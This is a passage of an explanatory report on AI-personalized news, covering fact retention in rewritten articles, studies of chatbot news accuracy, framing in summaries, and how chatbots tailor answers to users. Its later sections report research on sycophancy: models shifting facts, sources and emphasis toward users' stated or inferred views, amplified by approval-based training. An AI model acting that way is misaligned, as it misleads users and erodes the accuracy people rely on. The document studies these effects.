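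Take the inflation report that Anna and Ben read. Stored this way, it might consist of four records: the October rate, the September rate, the cheaper fuel and the rising rents. Each would carry its source and date. Call the full store $D$ and the records that the system picks for a reader with profile $p$ the subset $S(p)$. Then her version is

$$y_p = \text{write}(S(p)), \qquad S(p) \subseteq D$$

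Anna is a tenant, so her version includes the October rate and the rents. Ben drives to work, so his includes both rates and the fuel. An editor can trace every sentence in both versions to a record, which she can't easily do with a free rewrite. But the two neighbours share only one of the four facts, the October rate.

Shorter versions make this worse. If two readers each get $k$ of $n$ records, the number they are certain to share is

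$$|S(a) \cap S(b)| \geq 2k - n$$

and when $k$ is half of $n$ or less, that guarantee is zero. Chopra and colleagues split the regular DOGE story into 22 facts and counted five of them as core facts. Two readers with ten facts each might have none in common. An editor could prevent this by putting the five core facts in every version. Everybody would then learn that Republicans were objecting and why. But the researchers' list puts the court cases among the other 17 facts, so one reader might hear about them and the other might not.

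A second danger arises when the system breaks the reporting into records. Sannuta Raghu, who heads AI work at the Indian publisher Scroll, told Patterson that models reading an article look for subjects, objects and causes, and treat words like "likely", "reportedly" and "allegedly" as extra. Suppose an article reports that a minister allegedly took a bribe. If the record keeps only the minister and the bribe, the system has recorded an accusation as fact, and the error will appear in every version that uses the record. However, an editor who spots the error can fix it in one record, whereas a mistake repeated in several free rewrites must be corrected in each. Raghu's *The News Atom* (2025) sets out a blueprint for records that would keep each statement's attribution, timing and review history.

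Taking an article apart ruins some kinds of journalism. Cohn, for example, thinks the method would be "terrible" for "Frank Sinatra Has a Cold", Gay Talese's classic magazine profile. The method suits stories whose readers want clear and current facts.

### When the profile needs facts the article lacks

Both designs can fail when readers want to know more than reporters have found out. *Personalized News*, by a former technology and product chief of The Wall Street Journal, illustrates this with a small experiment from June 2023. AI models wrote an imaginary base story about Amazon's 2017 deal to buy the grocery chain Whole Foods, and then versions for an investor, a health-conscious shopper and a worried local resident.

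The base story was already wrong in saying that Amazon "has acquired" a company whose purchase had not yet closed. The investor's version added that the deal was Amazon's second-largest ever and that the American grocery industry was worth $650 billion, though the source material supported neither claim. It also called Amazon "your company" and promised that the deal would reward patient shareholders. The resident's version ended by urging people to fight for their community's shops. These were early models, and newer ones would probably invent less. But they would still have to say something about local jobs in a version for a reader who cares about them, and the announcement contained almost nothing on the subject.

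The former executive's suggested fix combines the two designs. Every version would open with the same short core, giving the price, the announcement date and the approvals still outstanding. A section for the individual reader would follow, drawing on work by a markets, food or local reporter. Software could assemble the pieces, but someone would still have to ask Whole Foods about its plans for its staff.

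## How many facts survive the rewriting

Chopra and colleagues told their rewriting agents not to omit or invent anything, then compared the versions fact by fact to check whether the agents had complied. Comparing the wording would not have shown this, because a rewrite is meant to change the wording. "Rents kept climbing" and "tenants are paying more" share no words but mean roughly the same thing, while "Inflation fell to 3.1 percent from 3.4" and "inflation rose to 3.4 percent from 3.1" contradict each other despite sharing nearly every word.

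### Matching facts by meaning

A small language model first breaks each version into factual claims, single statements that somebody could check. It works one sentence at a time, and for each one the researchers show it the three most similar examples from a set of 96 annotated by hand. Software then discards duplicates and sentence fragments.

A larger model picks out the core facts, limited to those a one- or two-sentence account would need. Everything else is supplementary, including any claim the model is unsure about, and the researchers allow supplementary facts to differ between versions. A simplified article may have to explain what a central bank does, for example, and that explanation should not count as an invention.

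The next step is matching. Software converts each fact into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, so that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. The similarity of two facts with embeddings $u$ and $v$ is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\text{similarity}(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

Identical sentences score 1. Two facts count as a match at 0.66 or above, the cutoff that agreed best with hand labels for 400 pairs. If a core fact has no match, OpenAI's GPT-5 checks whether the full text of the other article covers it. A separate check compares the numbers in the two versions, such as dates, amounts and percentages.

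This produces two measures. Let $C_R$ be the core facts of the regular version $R$, and $C_V$ those of a rewritten version $V$. Then

$$\text{kept} = \frac{|\{f \in C_R : V \text{ covers } f\}|}{|C_R|}, \qquad \text{supported} = \frac{|\{f \in C_V : R \text{ covers } f\}|}{|C_V|}$$

The share kept falls when a rewrite omits core facts, and the share supported falls when it adds invented ones. A fair test needs both measures, because the headline alone would be fully supported despite omitting core facts, and a copy of the whole article with three false claims added would still keep every core fact.

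As an example, the researchers compare the regular and simplified versions of the story about Republicans and the DOGE cuts. Musk leads the department in both versions, and that pair of statements scores 0.92. "Specific measures are drawing pushback from Republican lawmakers" matches a sentence about Republicans who worry that certain changes might hurt people, and barely passes at 0.68. The reason for the pushback, possible harm to industries, jobs and programs in the lawmakers' states, fails at 0.59. GPT-5 then found the reason in the full simplified article and counted it as a match.

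The software relied on a sentence about worry, which isn't the same as pushback. Its result is still right, because the simplified article says elsewhere that some lawmakers "are opposing certain changes".

### The results

Chopra's team ran this procedure on all 59,092 article versions from the experiments. The table gives each measure before and after GPT-5's second check.

| Version | Kept, similarity only | Kept, after GPT-5 | Supported, similarity only | Supported, after GPT-5 |
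|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 88.4% | 96.8% | 87.5% | 95.9% |
| Liberal | 90.0% | 98.0% | 87.7% | 95.8% |
| Entertaining | 72.0% | 97.5% | 73.5% | 97.7% |
| Less complex | 76.7% | 98.2% | 78.3% | 99.4% |
| More negative | 83.5% | 96.2% | 79.9% | 91.8% |
| More positive | 82.3% | 91.3% | 83.2% | 95.3% |
| Facts only | 86.4% | 96.2% | 87.4% | 95.8% |
| All versions | 82.4% | 96.5% | 82.0% | 96.3% |

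Overall, about 82 percent of core facts match on similarity alone, and about 96 percent match after a second check by GPT-5, so the higher figure depends on how far one trusts GPT-5. Its judgments seem fairly trustworthy, because the second check made the most difference for the entertaining and simplified versions, which change the wording most and so are hardest to match by similarity. GPT-5 also rejected some facts. It accepted about nine in ten of the regular version's unmatched facts when the rewrite was entertaining, but only about half when the rewrite was more positive.

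The more positive versions keep the smallest share of the original facts (91.3 percent), and the more negative ones have the smallest share of claims supported by the original (91.8 percent). The main news in the DOGE story is bad, so a cheerful version has to lose some of it, and the lawmakers' pushback becomes "valuable feedback". The negative version exaggerates the bad news. Where the regular version warns of "potential negative impacts", the negative one opens with criticism of the reforms for "crippling industries", as though the damage had already happened.

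The facts-only versions are no more accurate than the conservative and liberal ones. They keep 96.2 percent of the core facts, slightly less than the political versions, and their claims are about as well supported. Readers who choose the facts-only setting get a more neutral tone, but they may think they are also getting a more reliable article.

Numbers survive best. The rewrites keep 98.9 percent of the regular version's figures, and 99.7 percent of the figures in the rewrites come from the regular version. But the check covers only the figures, not what they describe, so a rewrite that swapped the two inflation rates, 3.1 and 3.4 percent, would presumably pass.

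### What the average means for two readers

An average of 96.5 percent sounds nearly perfect, but every article has several facts to lose. Suppose a story has ten core facts, each with a 96.5 percent chance of surviving, and suppose that losing one makes losing another neither more nor less likely. The chance that a version is complete is then

$$0.965^{10} \approx 0.70$$

If Anna and Ben read the story on different settings, the chance that both versions include every core fact is about $0.70^2$, or 49 percent.

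Ten core facts is probably too many. The researchers list five for the DOGE story, and at that number a single version is complete 84 percent of the time and two versions are both complete 70 percent of the time. Omissions are probably not independent either, since some stories must be harder to rewrite than others. If the lost facts are concentrated in a few articles, more versions are intact. With ten facts and the same average, the share of complete versions could be as low as 65 percent (if every faulty version lacks exactly one fact) or as high as 96.5 percent (if a few versions lose everything). The 70 percent estimate for ten facts is therefore near the pessimistic end.

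Incomplete versions also still have most of the facts. On the same assumptions, Anna and Ben would have in common an average of

$$10 \times 0.965^2 \approx 9.3$$

core facts out of ten. For the layer of the shared baseline that consists of facts, that is a good result, and probably better than two neighbours get from two different newspapers.

### What the test leaves out

The test measures each rewrite against the regular version, which is an AI summary of an Associated Press article of up to 1,000 words, so it can't detect what that summary dropped or got wrong. If the summary hypothetically kept 95 percent of the AP's core facts, a rewrite that kept 96.5 percent of those would have about 92 percent of the original's. Using the summary as the baseline suits the experiment, which needed the versions to agree with each other, but it gives less evidence of whether a reader gets what the AP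 reported.

A language model also makes the final decision, but it reviews only the facts that failed to match, so this second check can raise a score but never lower it. A false match at 0.68 stays in the results. OpenAI's models wrote the articles, extracted the claims, sorted them and did the final judging, so they may well miss the same errors. Sannuta Raghu's worry about "allegedly" applies here. If the extraction drops the word from both versions, an accusation in one will match a statement of fact in the other.

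Finally, both measures cover only core facts. In the DOGE story, that leaves out 17 of the 22 facts. It probably leaves out the worst additions too, such as the House speaker's praise for a "spring cleaning", because remarks by individual politicians are nearly all supplementary. The sorting is also inconsistent. The researchers' list for the regular version treats the court cases as supplementary, but their matching example for the same story includes them among six core facts.

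### Chatbots that find their own sources

The agents in TailorMadeTimes had an easier task than a chatbot because they were given a reliable article to rewrite. A chatbot usually has to find its sources as well as rewrite them.

One of the largest tests of how well chatbots preserve facts from the news is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters. In late May and early June 2025, journalists at 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They marked 2,709 answers for accuracy, sourcing, context, the separation of opinion from fact, and what the study calls editorialization, where an assistant adds words that aren't in its source and that imply a point of view.

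Of these answers, 45 percent had at least one significant problem, and 81 percent had some problem. Sourcing was the most common significant problem (31 percent of answers), followed by accuracy (20 percent) and missing context (14 percent). Gemini raised the overall rate considerably, with significant problems in 76 percent of its answers, mostly with sourcing, compared with 30 to 37 percent for the other three assistants. The journalists also asked the assistants to use their own broadcaster's reporting where possible. Ordinary users seldom do this, and it may have produced extra sourcing errors.

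Radio France supplied one of the worse examples. Asked whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, Gemini relied on a satirical radio segment, altered a quotation from it, and presented the satire as Radio France's reporting. It also linked to a British newspaper's video that contained none of the information. Mistakes like this can hurt the publisher. In BBC research published at the same time, 42 percent of adults said they would trust a news source less if an AI summary of its work had errors.

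The accuracy figure isn't directly comparable with the TailorMadeTimes results, which look far better, because Chopra's team scored individual facts and the EBU's journalists scored whole answers. If every answer made ten claims, each with a 98 percent chance of being right, about 18 percent of answers would contain an error. That is close to the EBU's 20 percent, but the ten claims are my assumption, and the journalists counted only significant errors.

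The pattern across questions is more worrying than the average. Only 9 percent of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup had a significant problem other than sourcing, compared with 40 percent for whether Viktor Orbán is a dictator, 47 percent for the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake and 48 percent for whether Donald Trump was starting a trade war. The assistants did worst on stories that were changing quickly or required separating opinion from fact, and political news often does both.

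Among answers marked by the BBC, though, the share with significant problems fell from 51 percent in its first round, published in February 2025, to 37 percent. The EBU (2025) said it was looking for ways to repeat the research on a rolling basis, but Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026), published in July, still used the October 2025 figures.

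A different test suggests that chatbots now get most simple facts right. For *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) spent two weeks in February 2026 asking six chatbots, including GPT-5 and two versions of Gemini 3, 2,100 questions based on same-day BBC reporting. The questions came from six regional services, including Arabic, Hindi and Turkish. The best systems answered more than 90 percent of the multiple-choice questions correctly, only hours after the BBC had reported the events. Their scores fell by 11 to 13 percent when they had to answer freely, which is closer to how people ask chatbots for news. The test doesn't replace the EBU's, because questions with one right answer don't measure context or slant.

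### Frames that models add or remove

Pastorino and Moosavi measured how often framing appeared in 15,499 one-sentence summaries of BBC articles, written by 27 AI systems. They counted a summary as framed if it led the reader to a particular interpretation, for instance through loaded words, an assignment of blame or a telling omission. Three OpenAI models labelled each summary by vote, and an expert in framing analysis labelled 320 of them for comparison. Agreement between the expert and the models (Cohen's kappa) was 0.616, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, which is respectable for a concept as hard to pin down as framing.

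The next step was to correct for the models' mistakes. The experts found a frame in 77.8 percent of the summaries that the models had called framed, and in 16.3 percent of those that the models had called unframed. So each summary counts as 0.778 or 0.163, and a system's framing rate is the average. If the models label 60 summaries in 100 as framed, the corrected rate is

$$\frac{60 \times 0.778 + 40 \times 0.163}{100} \approx 53\%$$

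That is also the rate for human-written summaries of political news, and nearly all the most capable AI systems exceeded it. In health and science, the human rate was 31 percent, and many of the larger systems exceeded that too. Some of the gap could come from the correction, which applies error rates measured on machine-written summaries to human-written ones, where the voting models may make different mistakes. The systems are also old, from the generation of GPT-4 and Claude 3. In addition, a yes-or-no label doesn't record whether a frame leaned left, leaned right or was merely dramatic.

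Still, people framed about half of their own political summaries, so it may be hard for anyone to write about politics without framing. Systems with extra training on BBC summaries added frames 8 to 19 percentage points less often than the same systems without it, so publishers can use such training to reduce framing.

Models also change the tone of what they summarize, sometimes by making it more neutral. In *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025) had four models summarize 1,000 interviews from the American broadcasters NPR and CNN. Another model classified each interview and summary as positive, negative or neutral, and the two classifications differed in 22 to 26 percent of cases, depending on the summarizing model. Negative interviews became neutral (9 to 13 percent of all summaries) more often than neutral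 interviews became negative (7 to 9 percent), and changes between positive and negative were rare. In 4 to 6 percent of cases, the summary was clearly closer to the opening third of the interview than to the middle, so a point a guest made later was a little more likely to be lost.

These models were small or ageing even in 2025, and tone is only one part of a frame. Some of the changes may also be noise, because a classifier that does not reliably separate "neutral" from "negative" will record shifts that a reader would not see.

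Toning a story down can mislead as much as sensationalizing it. *News is More than a Collection of Facts* (Liscio, Lorandi and Murukannaiah, 2025) gives the example of a 2002 article from the Japanese agency Kyodo News, which quoted campaign groups condemning the American plan on climate change. "The NGOs criticized the US plan" would be an accurate summary, but it would leave out how angry they were, even though the journalist had chosen to quote them.

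To test whether models could keep morally loaded words in summaries, researchers used 400 articles in which people had already marked such words, and summarized 60 of them with three models. The best model, Llama 3 70B, kept an average of 5.85 loaded words when given a plain request for a summary. It kept 6.49 when the request mentioned moral framing, 7.31 when it had to list the loaded words first, 8.75 when it got a list from a classifier trained on the human annotations, and 10.02 when it got the human annotators' own list.

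One automated test of factual consistency generates questions from the article and tries to answer them from the summary. It scored the two kinds of summary nearly the same, at 3.76 for the plain ones and 3.70 for those made with the classifier's list, even though the latter kept about 50% more loaded words. Two summaries can therefore be about equally accurate but differ considerably in moral force.

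The difference was smaller in human ratings than in the word counts. Crowd workers highlighted the morally framed passages in each article and rated, from 1 to 5, how well each summary preserved them. The plain summaries scored 3.15 and those with the human list 3.33, a statistically significant but small gain. The evaluators cared about quotations as well as single words. A model could also make the opposite error and add moral language to a passage that had none.

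### Why equal facts don't guarantee equal understanding

In the regular version of the DOGE story, Chuck Schumer accuses the administration of bypassing debate in Congress. The conservative and liberal versions both keep the accusation, but the conservative one says he made it "predictably" and the liberal one adds that he was "calling attention to the erosion of democratic norms". Readers of either version would learn that Schumer objected, but the conservative version presents the objection as routine and the liberal version as a warning worth taking seriously.

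The order of the facts matters too, but a fact-matching test ignores it because it treats an article as a set. Suppose fuel got cheaper in October after the government cut fuel duty and the world oil price fell. Anna's version reads, "Fuel got cheaper after the government cut duty. World oil prices also fell." Ben's reads, "Fuel got cheaper as world oil prices fell. The government also cut duty." Both versions contain the same three facts, and each would score 100 percent on the share kept and the share supported. But Anna will probably credit the government, and Ben the oil market. At the next election, whom they credit may affect their votes more than the inflation rate itself.

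People have always drawn different lessons from the same front page, but when everyone gets the same text, the wording doesn't depend on who is reading. A reader who dislikes the government still encounters the sentence that credits it. A tailored version can be slanted toward her views, which adds to her own bias.

Comparing texts cannot show whether these differences matter much. To find out, a researcher would have to give Anna and Ben their separate versions and then ask each why fuel got cheaper.

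## When chatbots tell different people different things

Anna and Ben can get different news without a slider. Suppose they both ask the same chatbot what is happening to prices, without requesting a slant. The chatbot has stored from earlier conversations that Anna rents her flat and dislikes the government, and that Ben drives to work and voted for the government.

The chatbot's answers to Anna and Ben could differ in three ways, which researchers often treat as one. It could give one of them a wrong fact, such as telling Ben that prices fell in October. It could give them different true facts, telling Anna about rents and Ben about fuel. Or it could give them the same facts with different emphasis, telling Anna that inflation is "still 3.1 percent" and Ben that it is "down to 3.1 percent."

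Chatbots should sometimes give different people different answers. *Epistemic Alignment* (Clark, Shen and colleagues, 2025) separates the requirements that every answer must meet from the context that helps a system choose among valid answers. For example, someone in Ohio who asks about "state senators" should get Ohio's. A wrong fact fails the requirements no matter who asks. Answers that include or emphasize different facts may all meet them, depending on what an answer must include, but people can disagree about what a news answer must include.

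### What gives the user away

The most direct source of differences between chatbots' answers is the question, in which a user may state an opinion outright or imply it through wording. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) separately tests the political information in contested terms, slanted premises and a biography of the user. For example, someone who asks how "the government's inflation crisis" began uses a loaded term and assumes the government is to blame.

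A chatbot can also draw on a stored memory or a persona (a description of the user). A remark a user made in March while planning a holiday may shape an answer about an election in November, even if she has forgotten making it. The chatbot can also use cues she didn't mean to give, such as her name, her dialect or the topics of her earlier questions.

*How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) finds that when users disclose both who they are and what they think, the combined effect on the model's answers is smaller than the sum of the separate effects. Models may also adjust their answers when users disclose nothing about themselves. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) argues that tests of a model's politics partly measure how it adjusts to the kind of person it infers is running the test.

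### How training for approval produces sycophancy

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with what the user already believes, and much of it probably comes from the last stage of training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare two answers and pick the better one. A reward model learns to predict their choices, and the chatbot learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. According to *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026), agreement with the user tends to look like quality, and raters choose sycophantic answers over correct ones at significant rates. The reward model learns this preference from their choices.

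A simple model shows how a slight preference can grow. Suppose raters choose the agreeable answer over the candid one 60 percent of the time. Reward models usually convert such choices into scores $r$ whose difference is the logarithm of the odds:

$$r_{\text{agree}} - r_{\text{candid}} = \ln\frac{0.6}{0.4} \approx 0.41$$

If training trades off reward against staying close to the original model $\pi_0$, the trained model $\pi$ has these odds of agreeing:

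$$\frac{\pi(\text{agree})}{\pi(\text{candid})} = \frac{\pi_0(\text{agree})}{\pi_0(\text{candid})} \times e^{\beta\,(r_{\text{agree}} - r_{\text{candid}})}$$

Here $\beta$ is how hard the training pushes for reward. If a model originally agreed half the time and $\beta$ is 5, the odds of agreeing become $1.5^5$, or about 7.6 to 1. The chatbot then agrees 88 percent of the time, although raters preferred agreement only 60 percent of the time.

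*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proposes changing training to block any rise in agreement with the user's stance, while keeping the model as close as possible to the one ordinary training would produce. *Via Negativa* is more pessimistic, arguing that collecting more comparisons can't help because the comparisons themselves are biased. Both could be right, since the proposed fix changes the training rule, not the amount of data.

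A single model can also learn to tailor its answers to each user's politics. In *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (2026), the small open model Mistral-7B answered about 19 to 24 percent of test questions differently depending on whether the prompt identified the user as a Democrat or a Republican.

### When the answer becomes wrong

A user's stated opinion reduces a chatbot's accuracy more than a persona does. Kelley and Riedl (2026), in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, gave nine models 999 multiple-choice questions in philosophy and law, with the user stating a strong belief in a wrong option. Accuracy fell by an average of 14 percentage points in philosophy and 15 in law, though some models lost only 2 or 3 points and others about 30. When the prompt also included a persona covering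 traits such as age, education and temperament, the losses were 15 and 16 points. So a reader who writes "I'm sure prices are falling, what's the rate?" probably runs a greater risk of getting a wrong answer than one whose chatbot only knows her age.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, also found that a user profile alone modestly lowered accuracy, by up to 4.3 percent, on questions in mathematics, common sense and general knowledge, where the user's identity is irrelevant.

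*When Personalization Misleads* (Sun, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark that gives a model a user's long chat history and then asks it a general-knowledge question. Three small models (Llama 3.1 8B and two versions of Qwen2.5) answered only 9 to 40 percent of these questions correctly, depending on the model and how the system supplied the history.

These scores are closer to a worst case than to everyday use. The researchers picked questions that resembled the user's past chats but couldn't be answered from them. Most of their prompts also told the model to answer "based on the relevant chat history", so a model could fail by following that instruction and relying on chats that didn't contain the answer.

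Their repair works inside the model, which processes text in layers, each producing a list of numbers called a hidden state. The researchers find the layer where the history most disturbs the probability of the right answer. A small classifier then reads the hidden state at that layer and estimates the chance $\hat{p}$ that the history is distorting a factual answer. If $h$ is the state without the history and $h'$ the state with it, the repair removes the difference whenever the risk reaches a threshold $\tau$:

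$$\tilde{h} = h' - v_u \quad \text{if } \hat{p} \geq \tau, \qquad \text{where } v_u = h' - h$$

Below the threshold, the best-performing version only shifts the state slightly, toward the history when it seems useful and away from it otherwise. With Llama 3.1 8B and retrieved chats, this raised factual accuracy from 8.8 to 80.4 percent, while accuracy on questions about the user fell only from 35.6 to 34.8 percent. A cruder version that either removes the history's influence or leaves it alone did as well on facts but lowered accuracy on questions about the user to 25.6 percent. The method needs access to the model's internals, so outsiders can't apply it to a commercial chatbot.

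Sun and colleagues also simulated learning using only language models, with small models as students and larger ones as teachers. Students of personalized teachers scored an average of 10.5 percent lower on a final question than students of ordinary teachers. But the ordinary teachers had instructions to explain step by step, and the personalized ones to answer concisely from the chat history, so some of the gap may be due to teaching style.

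Unintended cues can also shift factual answers. In *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025) took 8,011 real conversations between 1,396 people and chatbots and placed each one before questions whose answers shouldn't depend on who is asking. Most were yes-or-no questions. They then compared the models' responses across groups. On politically charged factual questions, including some about climate change, the models leaned toward a conservative worldview for older users and a liberal one for younger users. In some areas, including medical and legal questions, responses differed significantly between Black and white users, or between women and men, on more than half the questions.

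The study measured whether answers were consistent, not whether they were correct, but if one person gets "yes" and another gets "no" to the same factual question, one of them has been misinformed. Its method can detect very small shifts. Averaged over all the yes-or-no questions in one area, the differences by gender and ethnicity were roughly 0.1 or less in log odds. That would move a 50 percent chance of "yes" by at most two or three points, so most users would get the same answer whatever their gender or ethnicity.

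### When the facts are true but different

*From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (Hagar, 2026), the study closest to news, tested which sources six models cited when answering questions about the 2026 US midterm elections. Across 3,000 trials, every model got the same preset search results, and only the stored memory about the user changed. A memory that the user preferred a particular publisher raised that publisher's chance of appearing among the first three cited sources by 33 to 39 percentage points, which is arguably what the user wanted. But a memory that the user was a Republican, or one that the user distrusted mainstream media, shifted citations to the right, even though the user hadn't asked for right-leaning sources. The distrust memory also increased citations of sources carrying misinformation or conspiracy theories by 6.3 points, with large differences between models.

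These figures describe which sources the answers cited, and different outlets may report the same facts, such as a vote count. Still, readers who distrust the mainstream press get somewhat worse sources because of that distrust, and they are probably among the least likely to check them against a newspaper.

*ConsistencyAI* (Banyas, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) tested whether different demographic groups get the same facts. Each prompt described an invented American, including age, sex, occupation and home town, then asked for five facts about a topic such as abortion access or housing costs. The researchers ran 100 personas through 25 models on 15 topics and measured how close in meaning each model's answers were, using the kind of cosine similarity that Chopra and colleagues used to match facts.

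The average similarity score was 0.8555, with models ranging from 0.6719 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.9137 for Grok-4. Answers were most alike on the US trade deficit (0.9245), for which the government publishes standard monthly figures, and least alike on housing costs (0.8208), for which there are thousands of regional series to choose from. The scores don't measure the share of facts that matched, since two lists about housing will resemble each other even if they share no fact. The researchers didn't check whether the facts were true.

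Chatbots also vary when the same person asks twice, so the team had each model answer a single persona 100 times on the health effects of genetically modified food. Twenty of the 25 models varied more across personas than in this control. If personas made no difference, at least 20 models would do so by chance about once in 500 tries. But when the team compared only the names of organizations, people and places in the answers, the count was 14 of 25, close to an even split. Personas seem to affect what an answer emphasizes more than which names it mentions. The control covered only one food question, so it is weak evidence of how much answers on housing vary by chance.

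When asked whether the US-Mexico border was secure, Qwen3-Max opened some answers with facts about enforcement and others with the border's length. The personas who got the enforcement opening had an average age of 39, compared with 21 for those who got the length. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave minors a simpler answer that compared border documents to a library card, as a good teacher might.

Wang and colleagues measured omissions in answers to advice questions. They pooled the suggestions from many answers, marked which ones would be useful to each persona, and counted how many of those a response included. GPT-5.4 included 87 percent of the useful suggestions when it had no user profile and 34 percent when it had one, and the omissions varied with traits such as gender, age and physical health. If news questions worked the same way, a tenant who asked what a new budget changed might learn about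 the rent measures but not the tax that pays for them.

### When only the emphasis changes

Banyas and colleagues collected Qwen3's answers on the causes of the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, and two of the answers differed in emphasis. One stressed that Arab leaders had rejected the United Nations plan to partition the territory. The other stressed that Jewish and Arab nationalist movements both sought self-determination in the same place. Both statements are accurate, but the first places responsibility on one side.

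Kelley and Riedl tried to separate warmth from agreement. They had another model compare answers written with and without a persona, so that 50 percent would mean no difference. On requests for personal advice, the personalized answer was more emotionally validating 66 percent of the time but more accepting of the user's framing of the problem only 27 percent of the time, so the chatbots were kinder and also more willing to challenge the user. In debates, by contrast, the personalized answer was more open to the user's opinion 70 percent of the time. Irrelevant text of similar length, about Washington DC, had no such effect in the one model they checked.

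A chatbot can, however, soften its language without changing its position. Over ten rounds of argument, Qwen3 235B did not abandon its position significantly more often when given its opponent's persona. It did so more often when the opponent used personal experience throughout the rebuttals. Someone who responds to a news answer by describing her own struggle with rent may therefore shift the chatbot's position more than her stored profile would.

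Wang and colleagues found much stronger effects when the profile contained the user's preferences. On a scale from 0 to 100, where a lower score means the answer moved further toward the user's side, GPT-5.4's score fell from 76 without a profile to 10 with one. Eleven of the 13 models lost more than half their score. When the researchers reversed the preference in the profile, 94.8 percent of responses reversed too. Asking the model to consider first whether the personal information was needed helped only partly. With both a profile and memories, GPT-5.4-mini's score rose from 20 to 48, compared with 99.5 without any information about the user.

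### One group, several cues

Much of this research uses a single cue to represent a whole group. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) show why that is risky. They used 14.8 million prompts asking for medical, legal or salary advice, and signalled race and gender through names, earlier conversations and explicit labels. They also signalled race through dialect.

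How a prompt signalled race mattered more than which race it signalled. When the same cue was used for Black and white users, the resulting changes had a correlation of about 0.98, compared with only about 0.66 for different cues signalling the same race. In eight of the nine combinations of model and task, at least two cues led to opposite conclusions about which race fared better. A researcher using only one cue would have reached a conclusion that contradicted the majority of cues in 32.4 percent of cases for race and 22.6 percent for gender.

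This complicates the finding by Kearney and colleagues, who relied on earlier conversations. When Tonneau's team asked models to guess the user's race from such conversations, the models identified Black users less than 2 percent of the time. The reading level of the prompt, however, predicted the answers in all nine combinations. Older people may have gotten more conservative answers because of what they had been chatting about or how they wrote, not because the models had inferred their age. If so, the answers were still skewed, but it is unsafe to predict what older people in general will be told.

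### How much of this concerns news

Only Hagar tested questions about a current news event. The other studies are at varying distances from news.

| Study | Models | What the questions were about | Bearing on news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hagar | Six models | 2026 midterm elections | Direct, but for sources cited |
| Banyas and colleagues | 25, including Grok-4, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Policy topics often in the news | Close, but with no new events |
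| Kearney and colleagues | Llama 3 70B, Qwen3 32B | Political facts, medicine, law, benefits, pay | Partial |
| Kelley and Riedl | DeepSeek V3.1, Qwen 2.5 72B, Qwen3 235B, Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral Small 3.2, Grok 3 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 | Advice, debates, exam questions | Extrapolation |
| Wang and colleagues | GPT-5.4 and 5.4-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6, three Gemini 2.5 models, two Llama 3.1 and four Qwen3 | General knowledge, advice, personal disputes | Extrapolation |
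| Sun and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and 14B | General knowledge | Extrapolation |
| Tonneau and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo2 7B, GPT-5.2 | Medical, legal and salary advice | Extrapolation |

Chatbots could do better or worse on news than these tests suggest. They may do better when they have just retrieved an article, because they can follow its text, while the tested models answered from memory. They may do worse because early reports of an event often conflict, while exam questions have settled answers. A chatbot that tends to give users answers they like can then pick the report that suits the user without stating anything false.

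Newer models may also behave differently, though not necessarily better. Banyas and colleagues found no reliable link between a model's size or release date and its consistency. In tests by Wang and colleagues, a profile pulled GPT-5.4 much further toward the user's side than it did the smaller GPT-5.4-mini, which still scored 65.

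## What readers choose when they control the rewriting

A chatbot that adapts its answers to what it remembers about a person does so without asking her. When news organizations do ask, many people say no. In *The personalization opportunities at the WSJ*, Roush (2025) reports that Taneth Evans, head of digital at The Wall Street Journal, thinks new audiences expect personalization but says the paper's users answer "no, don't want it" when asked about it.

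### What people say they want

The Reuters Institute's *How audiences think about news personalisation in the AI era* (2025) surveyed people in 27 markets about how comfortable they were with websites and apps that choose content for them automatically. Close to half were comfortable with this for news, fewer than for weather, music or online television but more than for social media and video feeds.

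People who disliked automatic news selection gave conflicting reasons. A 61-year-old American woman said the algorithm was "always wrong about me", while a 76-year-old British woman wanted "a general overview" of the news and feared getting only the areas someone had picked for her. A more accurate algorithm would satisfy the first woman but make things worse for the second. Some respondents objected to the surveillance, or wanted to decide for themselves what to read. Those who welcomed automatic selection mostly said that it saved time or found them news about their own city or province, and a few thought an algorithm less biased than a human editor.

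The same survey asked about using AI to adapt the news, and each option interested fewer than 30 percent of people. Summaries and translations were the most popular, followed by customized home pages and alerts. Turning text into audio was among the least popular, although it topped the list of AI projects that news executives had planned for 2025.

The option to get news at different reading levels is the most popular in India and among the top three in Kenya, Nigeria and the Philippines, but among the bottom three in Finland, Norway and Japan. The Reuters Institute links this to literacy and reading proficiency. Finns are more likely to want translation, which would let them read news from abroad. People seem to want rewriting most where the original text is hard for them to read, which fits the claim that tailoring aids understanding.

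People who avoid the news or care little about it might gain most from AI personalization, but they are generally much less interested than others in any kind of it. People who avoid the news because they find it hard to understand are a partial exception. They are more interested than other avoiders in every option, and the gap is widest for adjusting the reading level.

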